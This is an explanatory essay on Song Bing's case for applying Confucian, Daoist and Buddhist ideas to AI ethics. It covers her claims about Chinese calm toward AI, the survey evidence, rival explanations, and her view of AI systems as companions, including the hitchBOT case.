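# Song Bing's case for bringing Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought into AI ethics and governance

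## Who Song Bing is and how her argument arose

Song Bing (宋冰, or Bing Song in the Western order) is a former lawyer and banker who directs the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, a research institution that brings together thinkers from East and West. Since late 2017 the center has held meetings between Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) scientists and philosophers. These meetings led to a book and to Song's own argument that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism, China's three main philosophical traditions, offer ideas about human beings and their place in the world that AI ethics needs and mostly lacks.

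Governments, companies and scientific bodies have issued many lists of principles for AI ethics, and most include similar principles. They say that AI systems should treat people fairly, respect their privacy and stay under human control, and that someone should answer for what the systems do. Song's complaint is about where these lists come from. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, quotes a passage in which Song describes international bodies campaigning to make their own principles the norm for everyone. Song's example is the European Union, whose white paper of February 2020 she reads as a plan to export European values. Di Toro, of the University for Foreigners of Siena, also sees an imbalance. She writes that Chinese scholars of AI ethics refer to Western philosophy all the time, while European and North American authors take very little interest in Buddhism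 or Confucianism. She gives no citation counts to support this, but she did find that Western authors have plenty of Chinese work to read, with 151 articles on AI ethics in China's main academic database for the first half of 2025 alone.

### From law and banking to philosophy

Song began by researching administrative law, competition law and comparative procedure, then practised for many years as a capital markets lawyer. She then spent more than a decade at Goldman Sachs in China. According to the South China Morning Post's *Song Bing* profile, she was chief operating officer and general counsel for the bank's China business, and general manager of Goldman Sachs Gao Hua, a joint-venture securities company in Beijing. In the Future of Life Institute's *Bing Song* questionnaire, she said she left because she cared about "big issues" and had lost interest in a "normal" professional life.

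Song Bing is Senior Vice President and Director of the China Center at the Berggruen Institute, according to the institute's *Bing Song* page, though older biographies list her as a vice president. She is also editor-in-chief of the institute's annual Chinese-language journal, *Cuilin*, and Caixin's *Song Bing* biography credits her with a 2021 collection on humanity and nature, *Out of Anthropocene*. So she came to the subject as a convener and editor, and the philosophers she had invited supplied much of her material.

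### The three traditions

Chinese writers often group Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism together as the Three Doctrines. Each includes schools that have disagreed with one another for many centuries, so a short description can only pick out common themes.

Confucianism goes back to Confucius, a teacher of the sixth and fifth centuries BCE. Its central value is *ren*, or humaneness, which people first learn in the family, through love and respect for parents and older siblings, and then extend to others. Confucians describe society through five relationships, each with duties on both sides: ruler and official, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger brother, and friend and friend. They aim to become a *junzi*, a morally noble person, through study, ritual and lifelong work on their own character. From the eleventh century, the Neo-Confucians widened this social ethics to include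 the rest of the world. One of them, Zhang Zai, wrote that all people are his brothers and sisters and all things his companions, a line Song returns to often.

Daoists start from nature. Their two great classics are the *Daodejing*, traditionally attributed to Laozi, and the *Zhuangzi*, named after a fourth-century BCE philosopher. *Dao* means "way". For Daoists, it is the source and course of everything that exists, and people live well when they go along with it and do not force matters. The usual illustration, retold in an extract from a book on the history of AI in China (Big Think, 2025), is a cook who carves an ox without effort because he has learned to let the knife follow the hollows of the animal's body. Daoism is also a religion with its own immortals, and its alchemists swallowed crystals and metals in the hope of living forever.

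Buddhism reached China from India about two thousand years ago, around the middle of the Han dynasty. Buddhists hold that nothing in ordinary experience lasts, that all sentient beings suffer, and that practice can free them from suffering. In Mahayana, the branch that took root in China, every sentient being has Buddha-nature, the capacity for awakening, and compassion is the central virtue.

Song builds on what the three traditions have in common. Confucians and Daoists both drew on the *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*, an ancient divination manual. From it they took the idea that the universe has three parts, heaven, earth and man, and that humans stand between the other two and depend on both. Buddhists pictured the universe differently but ranked humans no higher. All three also hold that a good society begins with individuals who work on themselves.

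Di Toro, who is sympathetic to Song's project, points out that the traditions differ despite this common ground. When Daoists and Buddhists call all beings one, they are making a claim about what exists. Mencius, the most influential early Confucian after Confucius himself, instead based concern for things on moral growth. He held that the noble person loves his family, therefore treats other people humanely, and therefore values things. On this view, care for the non-human world develops late and is weaker than the love one owes to kin. Whether the three traditions support a single position on machines depends a good deal on how much weight one gives to this difference.

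### The dialogues and the two editions of the book

The series began on December 27, 2017, at Peking University. More than forty people attended the meeting, titled "Humanistic Machines, Silicon-based Humans", according to the Berggruen Institute's *Peking University and the China Center Workshop* report. Chen Xiaoping, a roboticist whose team had built the humanoid robot Jia Jia and hoped to bring robots into Chinese households, gave the main lecture. In response, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang asked AI researchers whether people need AI to work for them or to think for them. Zhao feared that AI might provide for people's welfare while damaging their relationships with each other. He saw weapons as the worst danger and proposed a world political order strong enough to restrain high-risk actions. Several people in the audience, including the Confucian scholar Gan Chunsong and the political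 theorist Daniel Bell, later wrote for the book.

In June 2018 the Berggruen Institute (2018) committed $25.5 million to a research center on the Peking University campus, whose subjects included Chinese perspectives on AI and gene editing. The center then held a larger workshop with sixteen speakers in late March, probably in 2019. According to the Berggruen Institute's *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers* report, the philosophers asked questions and the AI scientists gave technical answers. Participants agreed that AI could not yet threaten human existence, but they worried about algorithmic bias, cyberattacks and the dominance of great powers in the field. The scientists thought a code of digital ethics was the most urgent need. The speakers also drew on more schools of thought than Song later did, counting the ancient schools of Mohism and Legalism among the Chinese sources for thinking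 about AI. Mohism, at least, seems an obvious choice, since the Mohists sided with artisans and inventors against the Confucian preference for handing down what already exists.

Throughout the series the organisers put the same questions to everyone, which the Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom* press release lists:

- What is the core of humanity, of nature and of the machine, and how is it changing in an age of frontier technologies?
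- What ethical framework, if any, should regulate relations between humans and machines?
- If AI is to learn or embody certain human values, which ones?
- Where should Chinese philosophical research go next?

CITIC Press published the results in Chinese in early 2020, in a volume of more than 300 pages with seventeen contributors and a long introduction by Song. The contributors' views differed. Zhao called unlimited technological progress a gamble that may prove dangerous. Yao Zhongqiu, a Confucian, took Zhang Zai's line about companions and applied it to AI. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher, wrote about building a harmonious society of humans and machines.

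The English edition, *Intelligence and wisdom* (Song, 2021), is smaller than the Chinese volume and rather different. It has an introduction by Song and nine chapters, according to the contents listed in *New Book*, a post on the Chinese philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way. Eight of the nine chapter authors had written for the Chinese volume; the American philosopher Roger Ames was new. The chapters by Chen and Zeng are missing, so the English edition is a book by philosophers, although the project began as a conversation between scientists and philosophers. Yao's chapter is also missing, which is a greater loss for readers who want to follow Song's thinking because her later work on AI as a companion starts from it.

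The publisher made five of the ten texts free to read, including her introduction. In 2023 Globethics, an applied ethics organisation, reprinted the introduction as Song (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and Chinese philosophers*.

### Her own writings

Song's contributions to the subject are short and scattered. Over time, she has moved from reporting a discussion to taking a position in it.

- **The introduction (2020, in English 2021).** In fourteen pages Song surveys what the contributors think, describes the three traditions and proposes values for AI ethics.
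- **The *Noema* essay.** Between the two editions she wrote a version for general readers in a magazine connected with the institute. Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, concentrates on why the prospect of powerful AI causes less alarm in China.
- ***Gongsheng Across Contexts* (2024).** This collection, which she co-edited, is about *gongsheng*, or co-becoming: the idea that beings exist through one another and change together. It gives her a general philosophy of relations into which AI can later fit.
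- **"Universal Camaraderie".** In this chapter she proposes that people regard AI systems as companions within a human ethical order. The Berggruen Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Human Relations* page, on the collection that contains it, adds her reason: the presence of such things can prompt people to examine themselves and grow.
- **The Tokyo lecture (May 30, 2025).** Song (2025), in *Ideas for a Changing World*, joins the pieces in one sequence for an audience at the University of Tokyo. She goes from the common origin of all beings to AI systems as things, then to companionship, and ends with human self-examination as the first priority.

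The institute's page also lists her pieces on AI and education and on ideas of immortality in China, which are peripheral to this argument. The Tokyo lecture is the best guide to her recent thinking.

### What she claims

Her thesis has three parts, and they are claims of different kinds.

Song holds that the existential risk of AI has caused much less panic in China than in the West, and she traces the difference to three lines of thinking: non-anthropocentrism, the view that humans are neither above nor separate from the rest of the world; a readiness to accept change and uncertainty; and the habit of self-reflection and self-cultivation, which leads people to look for the root of the problem in themselves. This explanation is a causal claim that evidence could support or refute. She offers it cautiously ("probably", "another likely reason", "perhaps") and cites no survey figures in the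 *Noema* essay.

Song also gives an account of what AI systems are. She told her Tokyo audience that they belong to *wu* (物), "things" in a very wide sense that includes people, animals, stones and tools. AI systems are unusually active things because they learn, adapt, store information and make decisions. Humans and AI systems also shape each other as both develop. She concludes that people should treat AI systems as companions.

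In the remaining part, she proposes foundational values, her term for the basic values from which more specific principles and rules should follow. In the passages that Di Toro quotes, she says these values should be relevant to all of humanity and to other forms of being, perhaps including conscious machines one day. They should also be open and adaptive, because the new technologies are widespread and embedded in one another and so affect people's lives in unexpected ways. Finally, they should be based on the oneness of all beings. Her candidates are harmony, meaning a balance among things that stay different, and compassion in the Buddhist sense.

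These parts do not all depend on one another. If people in China turned out to fear AI as much as anyone else does, Song's explanation would be wrong, but her view of AI systems as companions would not be affected. The values depend more heavily on the metaphysics. Someone who doubts that all beings are one can still favour harmony and compassion, but will need a different reason.

### Report and argument

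Readers have sometimes disagreed about whether Song is reporting other people's views or giving her own. Gardels, in *The East Has A Philosophy For The Future*, presents the *Noema* essay as a report on the Beijing seminars, with some musings of Song's own. The book from which Big Think took its extract quotes her as explaining in her own right why "China does not fear AI". Both descriptions are fair, because she reports others' views and gives her own within the same few pages, sometimes in neighbouring sentences.

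You can usually tell from Song's wording whether she is reporting other scholars' views or giving her own. When she writes "many Chinese philosophers" or "some Confucian and Daoist scholars", she is reporting. Many of these philosophers, she says, fear for human autonomy and the meaning of life, and the Confucians are the most worried, because robots that care for the elderly or stand in for relatives threaten the family ties on which their ethics rests. When she writes "which I call", as she does of "humanistic dynamism", her name for the Confucian habit of anticipating and managing change, the idea or at least the label is hers. The calls at the end of the essay to give up zero-sum competition and unbridled individualism are also hers. In the introduction, page numbers help separate the two. The passages that Di Toro cites on the traditions come from pages 4 and 5, and those on foundational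 values come from pages 9 to 12, where Song is arguing for herself.

Her broad statements about the traditions, such as the claim that none of the three gives humans a supreme position in the universe, are hard to classify because she neither attributes them to anyone nor marks them as opinion. They are best taken as her own reading of a very large literature, and another scholar could dispute that reading.

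In the *Noema* essay, Song attributes the idea of AI as a companion to "some Confucian and Daoist scholars" who have begun to think along those lines. In the later Tokyo lecture, she defends the idea herself, and a note on her slide credits Yao Zhongqiu with first analyzing AI in these terms.

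## Why the three traditions might make AI less frightening

Song's explanation for the milder panic in China concerns existential risk, the chance that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take control from it. The explanation relies mostly on non-anthropocentrism and ease with change, and less on self-cultivation, which has more to do with how people should act than with what they fear.

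### Humans as one part of the world

Song defines anthropocentrism as the view that humans stand above nature because they alone have reason and self-consciousness. She contrasts it with the three-part universe of the *Book of Changes*, in which yin and yang, two forces that oppose and complete each other, work alongside heaven, earth and man. Humans have a special ability to learn from nature and help heaven and earth flourish, but they do well themselves only if they follow nature's laws, for example by living according to the seasons. This classical picture gives humans an important role, but no right to use the rest of the world as they please.

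The Daoists go further in playing down human rank. Laozi says that man takes his law from the earth, the earth from heaven, and heaven from the Dao, which simply is what it is. Zhuangzi taught that heaven, earth and man came into being together and are one. Buddhists give human rank the least importance, since they regard all sentient beings as equal and humans as only one kind among them.

Song suggests that this view of the world could make AI less frightening. She writes that people have always lived alongside other forms of existence that are more capable than humans in some ways. Daoists also tell of many immortals, so a digital being could be just one more kind of super-being. Her reasoning seems to be that people who never placed humans above everything else would feel less threatened by something more intelligent.

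That is plausible for fears rooted in pride. But existential risk is about survival and control, and a person can be humble about humanity's rank and still not want it to die out. The immortals are also an odd precedent for AI, because in Daoist religion they are mostly people who reached that state through long practice and live in accord with the Dao. Nobody manufactured them or had to engineer their good conduct.

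Song also concedes that the human-centred outlook is still prevalent in "rapidly industrializing China". If so, this weakens her explanation, because many of the people whose calm she wants to explain do not hold the belief that is supposed to cause it.

### The same premise as a reason for restraint

Song also draws on the unity of humans and nature to argue for restraining AI. She writes that because AI is not a "natural" development, respect for natural ways of life should guide it and sometimes suppress it. She adds that many philosophers in China have been calling for this.

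A person can be calm about AI and still want to limit it. But someone who believes that humans flourish only by following nature, and that AI is not natural, has another reason to worry about it. Whether the belief in following nature reassures or alarms depends on whether machines are part of nature. *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations*, the introduction to the book from which Big Think took its extract, describes this as a question that returns with every technological upheaval. The question is whether machines are among the "ten thousand things" that share in the Dao or break the continuity that links heaven, earth and humans. Song has leaned both ways. The *Noema* essay places AI outside the natural order, while Song's Tokyo lecture counts AI systems among the myriad things that come from the Dao.

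Song's first premise in the *Noema* essay is that the three traditions deny humans a supreme position and do not see humans and nature as competitors. This might be called "non-domination", though she does not use the word there. The word fits her view of how people should treat rivers and animals, but it fits her remarks on AI less well, since people who suppress a technology are exercising power over it. Political philosophers also use the term differently, to mean freedom from another person's arbitrary power.

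### Ease with change

Song's other main reason comes from the *Book of Changes*, whose core teaching, as she reads it, is that constant change is the ultimate reality. She contrasts this with the idea of static "being" in European thought.

Song finds an acceptance of change in each tradition. Mencius praised Confucius as the "timeous" sage, meaning that Confucius taught what suited the moment and had no fixed dogma. Zhuangzi warned against rigidity, and since the Han dynasty people have associated Daoism with moving with the times. Buddhists hold that everything in perceived reality is impermanent and in some sense illusory, so changes matter less. Song also quotes the line "There is no situation without a way out" from Richard Wilhelm, the German missionary who translated the *Book of Changes*.

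These ideas could help a person face a lost job or an unfamiliar machine, but they are harder to apply to extinction. Wilhelm advises that people can plant the seed of a new situation even at the worst moment, which assumes that some people survive. People who warn of existential risk treat it differently from other dangers because nobody could recover from it. Acceptance of change therefore explains calm about disruption much better than it explains calm about human extinction, which is the calm Song set out to explain.

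### What the surveys show

Since Song wrote her essay, pollsters have found a large difference in mood between China and the West. Ipsos, a polling company, questioned 23,532 adults in 32 countries online between March 20 and April 3, 2026. It asked whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, and whether they make people excited. Malay Mail (2026) gave these results:

| | More benefits than drawbacks | Excited |
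|---|---|---|
| China | 85% | 83% |
| Malaysia | 70% | 70% |
| Global average | 55% | 51% |
| Western Europe | 44% | 38% |
| United States | 38% | 33% |

An online poll in China probably reaches city dwellers and educated people more easily than others, so the Chinese figures may be somewhat high. But the New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) cites another survey with a similar result. In that 2025 survey of 47 countries, by the accounting firm KPMG, 69 percent of people in China said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

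Both surveys are about AI in general, and someone can like today's chatbots and still fear future ones. A survey of students at elite Chinese universities, published by the Jamestown Foundation, is more relevant to Song's claim. The students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, as the least likely cause of human extinction on a list that included nuclear war, climate change, natural disasters and pandemics. This supports her description of the mood, at least among students, but the survey had no matching Western group, so it cannot show a difference from the West.

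Fear of unemployment looks different. In S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026), about half of adult internet users in both China and the United States agreed that AI might replace their jobs. In South Korea, which also has a long Confucian and Buddhist history, the share was two-thirds. Song writes at one point of less panic in "the East" as a whole, but the South Korean figure does not support that claim, at least on jobs.

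Malaysia poses a different problem for Song's argument. Most Malaysians are Muslims, yet their views of AI are much closer to those of the Chinese than to those of Western Europeans. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, by the Gallup pollster Diego-Rosell (2026), found that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries and that Western countries were very worried. If optimism is the usual attitude around the world, Western worry needs explaining at least as much as Chinese calm does, and the three traditions cannot do much to explain that worry.

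Opinion also changes faster than traditions do. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by 12 percentage points in Germany between 2022 and 2025, by 10 in France and by 9 in China. An ancient philosophy might explain why China started from a higher level, but it cannot explain a three-year rise that also occurred in Germany and France.

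### Other explanations

Journalists and scholars mostly explain Chinese optimism about AI by looking to recent history. The New York Times starts with daily life. Driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen Chinese cities, most leading chatbots are free, and companies have built AI assistants into apps for shopping and finding restaurants. People notice these benefits every day, while mass unemployment still seems remote. The government also promotes the technology. Its "A.I.+" plan aims to spread AI through over 70 percent of society by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

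The state may also be hiding some of the worry. Censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and state media have likened people concerned about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. China allows no independent labour unions, which in the West have been among the loudest critics of AI. Low public alarm in China is therefore weaker evidence that people are privately unworried than it would be in a country with a free press.

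Trust in regulation is another possible explanation. Some Chinese parents told the newspaper that they let their children use AI toys because they believe the government would not permit harmful ones. In the Jamestown Foundation's survey, about 85 percent of the students wanted the government to regulate AI and 6 percent opposed it. The students may feel safe partly because they expect someone to oversee AI.

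Another explanation is historical memory. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, said in an interview with the *People's Daily*, translated in 2026 by the China newsletter Pekingnology, that Europeans and Americans lived through the early industrial revolutions and remember how painful the adjustment was. Those technologies were already mature by the time they reached China. Many Chinese people have also seen their country grow rich through technology within a single lifetime. The writer Afra Wang, whom The New York Times quotes, has a grandmother who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now shops online while delivery drones fly over her home.

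Some of these memories are unhappy. In Asterisk, Zilan Qian points to the mass layoffs of the 1990s and argues that optimism and fear in people who lived through them can look the same from outside. A worker who rushes to learn AI tools because she is afraid of being left behind may be hard to tell from one who enjoys them. This would fit S&P Global's finding that Chinese respondents were as likely as Americans to think AI might take their jobs.

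Even Xinhua, the state news agency, leaves philosophy out of *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), which lists practical benefits, legal safeguards and "a society accustomed to rapid change". The last of these is close to the acceptance of change that Song describes, but it could refer to forty years of economic growth as easily as to the *Book of Changes*.

Song could reply that China modernised so fast partly because its culture was already at ease with change. That may be true, but it makes her explanation very hard to test. Pollsters would have to compare groups within China, such as practising Buddhists and Daoists with everyone else, but these surveys compare whole countries. For now, the explanations based on recent history have more evidence, and the three traditions are best treated as a possible background influence.

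### Chinese warnings, old and new

A famous story in the *Zhuangzi* is wary of technology, which counts against the idea that the three traditions make people calm about it. *The Notion of the Machine Heart (ji xin 機心) in the Zhuangzi* recounts how Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, meets an old man watering his field. The man climbs down a tunnel to the well, fills a jar, carries it up and pours it out, with great effort and little result. Zigong tells him about the well-sweep, a pole with a weight at one end that lifts water easily. The old man already knows about it but would be ashamed to use it. His teacher taught him that people who use machines come to do everything in a machine-like way and end up with a "machine heart", a scheming mind that has lost its simplicity and can no longer hold the Dao.

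The *Zhuangzi* is a compilation of writings by Zhuangzi and others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on it, so it has no single position on technology. Later in the same episode, Confucius criticises the gardener for looking after his inner life but ignoring the outer world, and readers disagree about whether the author shares this criticism. The gardener also worries about what the well-sweep would do to the person who uses it, not that it will kill anyone. His concern is closer to present-day worries about people who let AI do their thinking. Still, the story shows that a reader can find distrust of machines in the same book that Song quotes on adaptability.

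In a talk on classical Chinese literature hosted by the Berggruen Institute, Professor Zhang argued that philosophers' disdain for technology did little to stop it, and pointed to the many inventions of the Warring States period and of the Han, Tang, Northern Song and Yuan dynasties. Song agreed that the philosophies of ancient China did not seem to inhibit its technologies. But if hostile philosophers had so little effect on technology, it is not clear why friendlier ideas from the same books should have a large effect on how people feel about AI now. Zhang also found that people in the old stories met new technologies with doubt and a fear of the unknown, which does not fit the ease with change that Song describes.

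Living philosophers are divided as well. Zhao Tingyang is deeply versed in Chinese thought, and it has not made him calm about AI. His chapter on technological progress as a gamble comes first in Song's own Chinese volume, according to the Berggruen Institute's list of its contents. The image suits existential risk, because a player who keeps staking everything needs to lose only once. Zhao has held such views for years. In *The Bostrom of China?*, Jeffrey Ding translated a long essay in which Zhao takes superintelligence seriously, and compared him to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for warning about it. Zhao's essay collection *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities When AI Speaks Its Mind* (2027) includes an essay on how AI could become self-conscious.

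Some of China's scientists and policy experts are worried about advanced AI. Zeng Yi, who wrote the chapter on a harmonious society of humans and machines, signed the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2026 interview, Xue Lan called loss of control the most concerning of the three main risks and said that it had already begun to emerge. He thinks humanity must avoid the stage at which AI improves itself without human engineers, because nobody could then know how capable it would become. The interview, which was full of praise for government policy, appeared in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's own newspaper. In the same year, Xi Jinping told party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control", according to The New York Times. The Macau Post Daily commentary *Superintelligence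 development* asks what will happen if a superintelligence that people hope will be "super-altruistic" turns out to be "super-malevolent".

These experts may be a minority, and the public can be optimistic even when experts worry. But Song's explanation should apply best to people who know the traditions well, and the subheading of the *Noema* essay refers only to why "some Chinese philosophers" are less alarmed. That narrower claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't explain the mood of a whole country.

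### The doubt that machines will surpass people

Song gives another, largely unrelated reason for calm. Many Chinese philosophers, she writes, "are simply not convinced" that machine intelligence will exceed that of humans. She groups this view under non-anthropocentrism, but it fits poorly there, since believing that no machine could match the human mind ranks humans rather highly.

The doubt was common in many countries when she wrote, and she still held a version of it in May 2025. In her Tokyo slides, she describes machine intelligence as domain-specific and poor at transferring what it has learned between domains.

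Events in 2026 have removed most of this support. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus that had been unsolved since 1991. In November the evaluator METR reported that public AI models could complete, about half the time, tasks (mostly in software) that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. General-purpose models now do both kinds of work, so "domain specific" no longer describes them well. Some of the unevenness remains. Google researchers gave the five best models questions that people find easy and required them to be right on every repeated try and close variant. The models averaged only 86 percent.

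Song's slides also list things that machines lack, such as emotions and inner feelings. She may be right, but a system without feelings can still be dangerous if it is capable enough and pursues the wrong goal. Anyone who was calm about AI because they thought machines would never outthink people now needs another reason to be calm.

Robin Wang, a contributor to Song's volume, starts from a line in the *Daodejing* that says the bright Dao appears dim. *The Bright Machine and the Dim Human* (Wang, 2026) proposes that people stop asking whether they are smarter than machines and ask instead what kind of clarity humans have. A Daoist can make this argument however capable AI becomes. It answers the worry about human worth, but not the worry about human safety.

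### If the explanation fails

Even if Chinese optimism comes from free chatbots, fast growth and trust in the state, and has almost nothing to do with the three traditions, Song's non-anthropocentrism could still be right as ethics. Whether humans should see themselves as one part of a larger whole does not depend on how many people in China already do. Song partly admits this when she says that human-centred thinking is common there, since that means Chinese people would also have to recover the older view.

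The outlook may even be better off without the explanation. Big Think's extract warns that arguments for a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy can easily serve business interests and geopolitical ambitions. A company that wants to sell robots would welcome the claim that its customers come from a tradition that didn't fear them, but would be less pleased with the other half of Song's premise, that respect for natural ways of life is sometimes a reason to suppress AI.

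Without the claim about attitudes, that second half is the more useful one, because it gives people a reason to limit AI whether or not they fear it. It needs more work before anyone could apply it. The gardener would have ruled out the well-sweep, and Song does not say in the *Noema* essay which ways of life count as natural, or how to tell a use of AI that people should guide from one they should suppress.

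## AI systems as companions

In her later work, Song counts AI among the myriad things and asks people to treat it as a companion. She calls this attitude universal camaraderie (民胞物与), a four-character abbreviation of Zhang Zai's line that all people are his siblings and all things his companions.

### From one origin to companionship

Written out, the argument that Song gave in Tokyo has five steps:

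1. All things share one origin and are not fundamentally separate.
2. *Wu* (物), or "things", include humans, other creatures, inanimate objects and the objects that people make.
3. AI systems are therefore *wu*, and "active" ones, because they learn and adapt, store what they learn and make decisions.
4. Humans and AI systems therefore interact and shape each other as they develop.
5. People should therefore treat AI systems as companions.

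Song calls the first step metaphysical Oneness. She takes it from the *Daodejing*, where the Dao gives rise to One, One to Two, Two to Three, and Three to the myriad things. She also draws on the idea of *qi*, a substance common to everything in the universe, which the historian Qian Mu described as always active. No experiment could confirm this, though a physicist might accept a weaker version, since people and stones consist of the same kinds of particles. But few people think that sharing these particles gives them obligations to stones. For the argument to work, a shared origin has to create obligations, as having the same parents does.

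The idea of things as companions comes from the "Western Inscription", a short text that Zhang Zai (1020–1077) put on the west wall of his study. He writes that heaven is his father, earth is his mother, and whatever fills the space between them is his own body. If heaven and earth are everyone's parents, other people are siblings and things also belong to the household. Zhang ranks things slightly below people, however, by calling them companions rather than siblings. He offers all this as a way of seeing the world and does not try to prove it.

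Song's other Neo-Confucian source is Wang Yangming (1472–1529), who taught that humans have an innate moral knowing and that plants, trees, tiles and stones have it too. The tiles are useful to Song because people make them, as they make AI systems. But Wang adds that even heaven and earth could not exist without the innate knowing in humans, which gives the human mind a more central place than Song's non-anthropocentrism seems to allow.

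Yao Zhongqiu extended Zhang's idea from things in general to AI. His Chinese title replaces "things" with "artificial intelligence" in Zhang's phrase "things, my companions". The English title in the Berggruen Institute's list of contents, "Artificial Intelligence, Human beings and Things", loses the allusion.

The argument is weakest between its last two steps. The smallpox virus came from the same source as everything else, adapted, and shaped human history, yet hardly anyone regrets that doctors wiped it out. Song could answer that people may destroy a companion for a good reason. Her texts are compatible with this answer because they rule out only wanton destruction. By the same reasoning, people could shut down a dangerous AI system and still regard it as a companion.

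The argument also depends less on its third and fourth steps than it seems to. Zhang's line already covers stones, and Song extends companionship to inorganic things, so an AI system would be a companion even if it never learned anything. Its ability to learn and decide makes the relationship closer, or in Song's words "a pronounced type" of mutual shaping.

### Co-becoming

Song's general term for such relationships is co-becoming, *gongsheng* in Chinese and *kyōsei* in Japanese. The Berggruen Institute's *co-becoming* page defines it as a view that the world is made up of "mutually embedded, coexistent, and co-generating entities". The Chinese and Japanese words also mean symbiosis in biology, as when a fungus and an alga live as one body in a lichen. As Noema's *The Philosophy Of Co-Becoming* explains, Song uses symbiosis to question whether anything, including a person, is a self-contained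 individual.

Coexistence requires much less than co-becoming, in which both sides change. Two neighbours who never speak coexist without changing each other. Using a tool can change a person, as the gardener in the *Zhuangzi* feared when he refused to use a well-sweep, though the tool stays the same. But someone who talks to a chatbot every day may come to write differently or expect more patience from her friends, and the company behind it may use such conversations to train the next version.

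Song also thinks people shape AI at a deeper level. According to the summary of the Tokyo lecture by Niimoto (2025), in *[Report]7th Academic Frontier Lecture Series 2025*, AI is a mirror of its makers because it is designed to model how the human brain works. Its design reflects ideas about what a human being is, and people can reconsider those ideas when they see the result. The comparison with the brain is loose, but the comparison with a mirror fits language models well, because they learn mostly from what people have written.

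Song uses "co-becoming" both for something that happens anyway and for something people should aim for. In her slides, she states as fact that humans and AI systems "co-evolve". In Niimoto's report, seeing AI as a reflection of humans opens a path to co-becoming, which makes it sound like an achievement. But mutual shaping can go badly. Casinos adjust their slot machines to gamblers' habits, and the machines in turn change those habits. If co-becoming is an ideal, Song needs a standard for telling good shaping from bad, and the fact that the shaping is mutual does not provide one.

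### What companions are owed

Song asks how people should "care for" *wu*, and her lecture partly answers this. Companions share a sense of common origin, similarity in kind and togetherness. An old Chinese rule against 暴殄天物, wantonly wasting or destroying the things that heaven has created, follows from this. Applied to AI, the rule would count against building systems carelessly and throwing them away, though Song does not work through any cases.

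Song also asks people to treat their dealings with things as "catalysts" for self-examination, in the words of the Berggruen Institute's summary of her chapter "Universal Camaraderie". On her view, a company that finds its hiring software rejecting women, for example, should not only correct the software but also examine what the software learned from the company's own past decisions.

None of this shows that AI systems are conscious, have rights or are people's equals. A stone is also a companion in this sense, and no one concludes from that that it has rights. Song denies that today's machines have feelings.

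That denial is hard to reconcile with her claim that companionship includes "mutual feelings". If machines have no feelings, then feelings between a person and a machine cannot be mutual in the ordinary sense. She may have in mind the Chinese idea of resonance, in which things respond to each other as one string vibrates when someone plucks another. Zhang Zai speaks of his "capacity to resonate" in the passage she quotes. Resonance does not require an inner life, but it is much less than most people mean by feeling.

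### The destruction of hitchBOT

One of Song's slides, headed "AI Systems for Human Reflection", shows the hitchhiking robot hitchBOT with the question "Will humans love us back?" Song gives no argument on the slide, and the picture comes from a June 2015 post, two months before vandals destroyed the robot. But hitchBOT's case is a good test of her principles.

Researchers at Ryerson University in Toronto built hitchBOT, a 1.2-metre-tall robot that relied on strangers for lifts. It had crossed Canada and parts of Europe safely, but lasted only two weeks in the United States before someone damaged it beyond repair, according to DW's *Hitchhiking robot wrecked in Philadelphia* (2015). Its earlier travels included a wedding, a comic convention, a portrait sitting in the Netherlands and a week with a heavy metal band, according to Associated Press' *Hitchhiking robot's cross-country trip in US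 ends in Philly* (2015). One of its creators, Frauke Zeller, said she was most concerned about the children who loved it, and the team withheld the last photograph to spare them.

If hitchBOT was only property, the vandals wronged the researchers, who lost the robot and the rest of their experiment. The vandals could put this right by paying for both. On this view, the researchers would have wronged nobody if they had smashed hitchBOT themselves for fun at the end of the trip.

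Song's principles imply that the researchers would have done wrong in that case too, because they would have wasted a thing for no reason, and owning it does not excuse waste. Taking the robot apart to reuse its motors would be fine. Her principles also make it relevant to ask about the vandals' character and what kind of society produces people who wreck something that depends on strangers' kindness. The question on the slide, though written in the robot's voice, is about humans.

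A critic can explain most of this without Oneness. The children's distress is a harm to people, and Kant's argument that cruelty to animals hardens a person towards humans might also apply to attacking a friendly-looking robot. An example that isolates what Oneness adds is a robot that nobody has met, which its owner destroys in private without becoming any crueller. Song's view implies that even this is a small wrong if the owner had no good reason. Some readers will agree because they dislike waste, but many will see nothing wrong. The case supports her claim that people can learn about themselves from how they treat machines, but it gives much less support to the metaphysics.

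### Li Chenyang and degrees of moral standing

Song mainly asks how people should act towards AI. Li Chenyang, a philosopher who contributed to both editions of her book, also asks whether AI could itself be a moral agent, a being that can tell right from wrong and act on it. He thinks Confucians can accept AI as a moral agent more easily than some Western philosophers. For Kant, moral standing depends on being rational, so an AI system is either a full member of the moral community or not a member. Confucians allow degrees of moral standing, and in a passage that Di Toro quotes, Li writes that their doctrine of graded love gives them "more room to accommodate and embrace AI beings as moral agents".

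Mencius's scale runs from family through other people to things. Song places AI among the things, but Li would move some systems closer to people because those systems make decisions with moral consequences.

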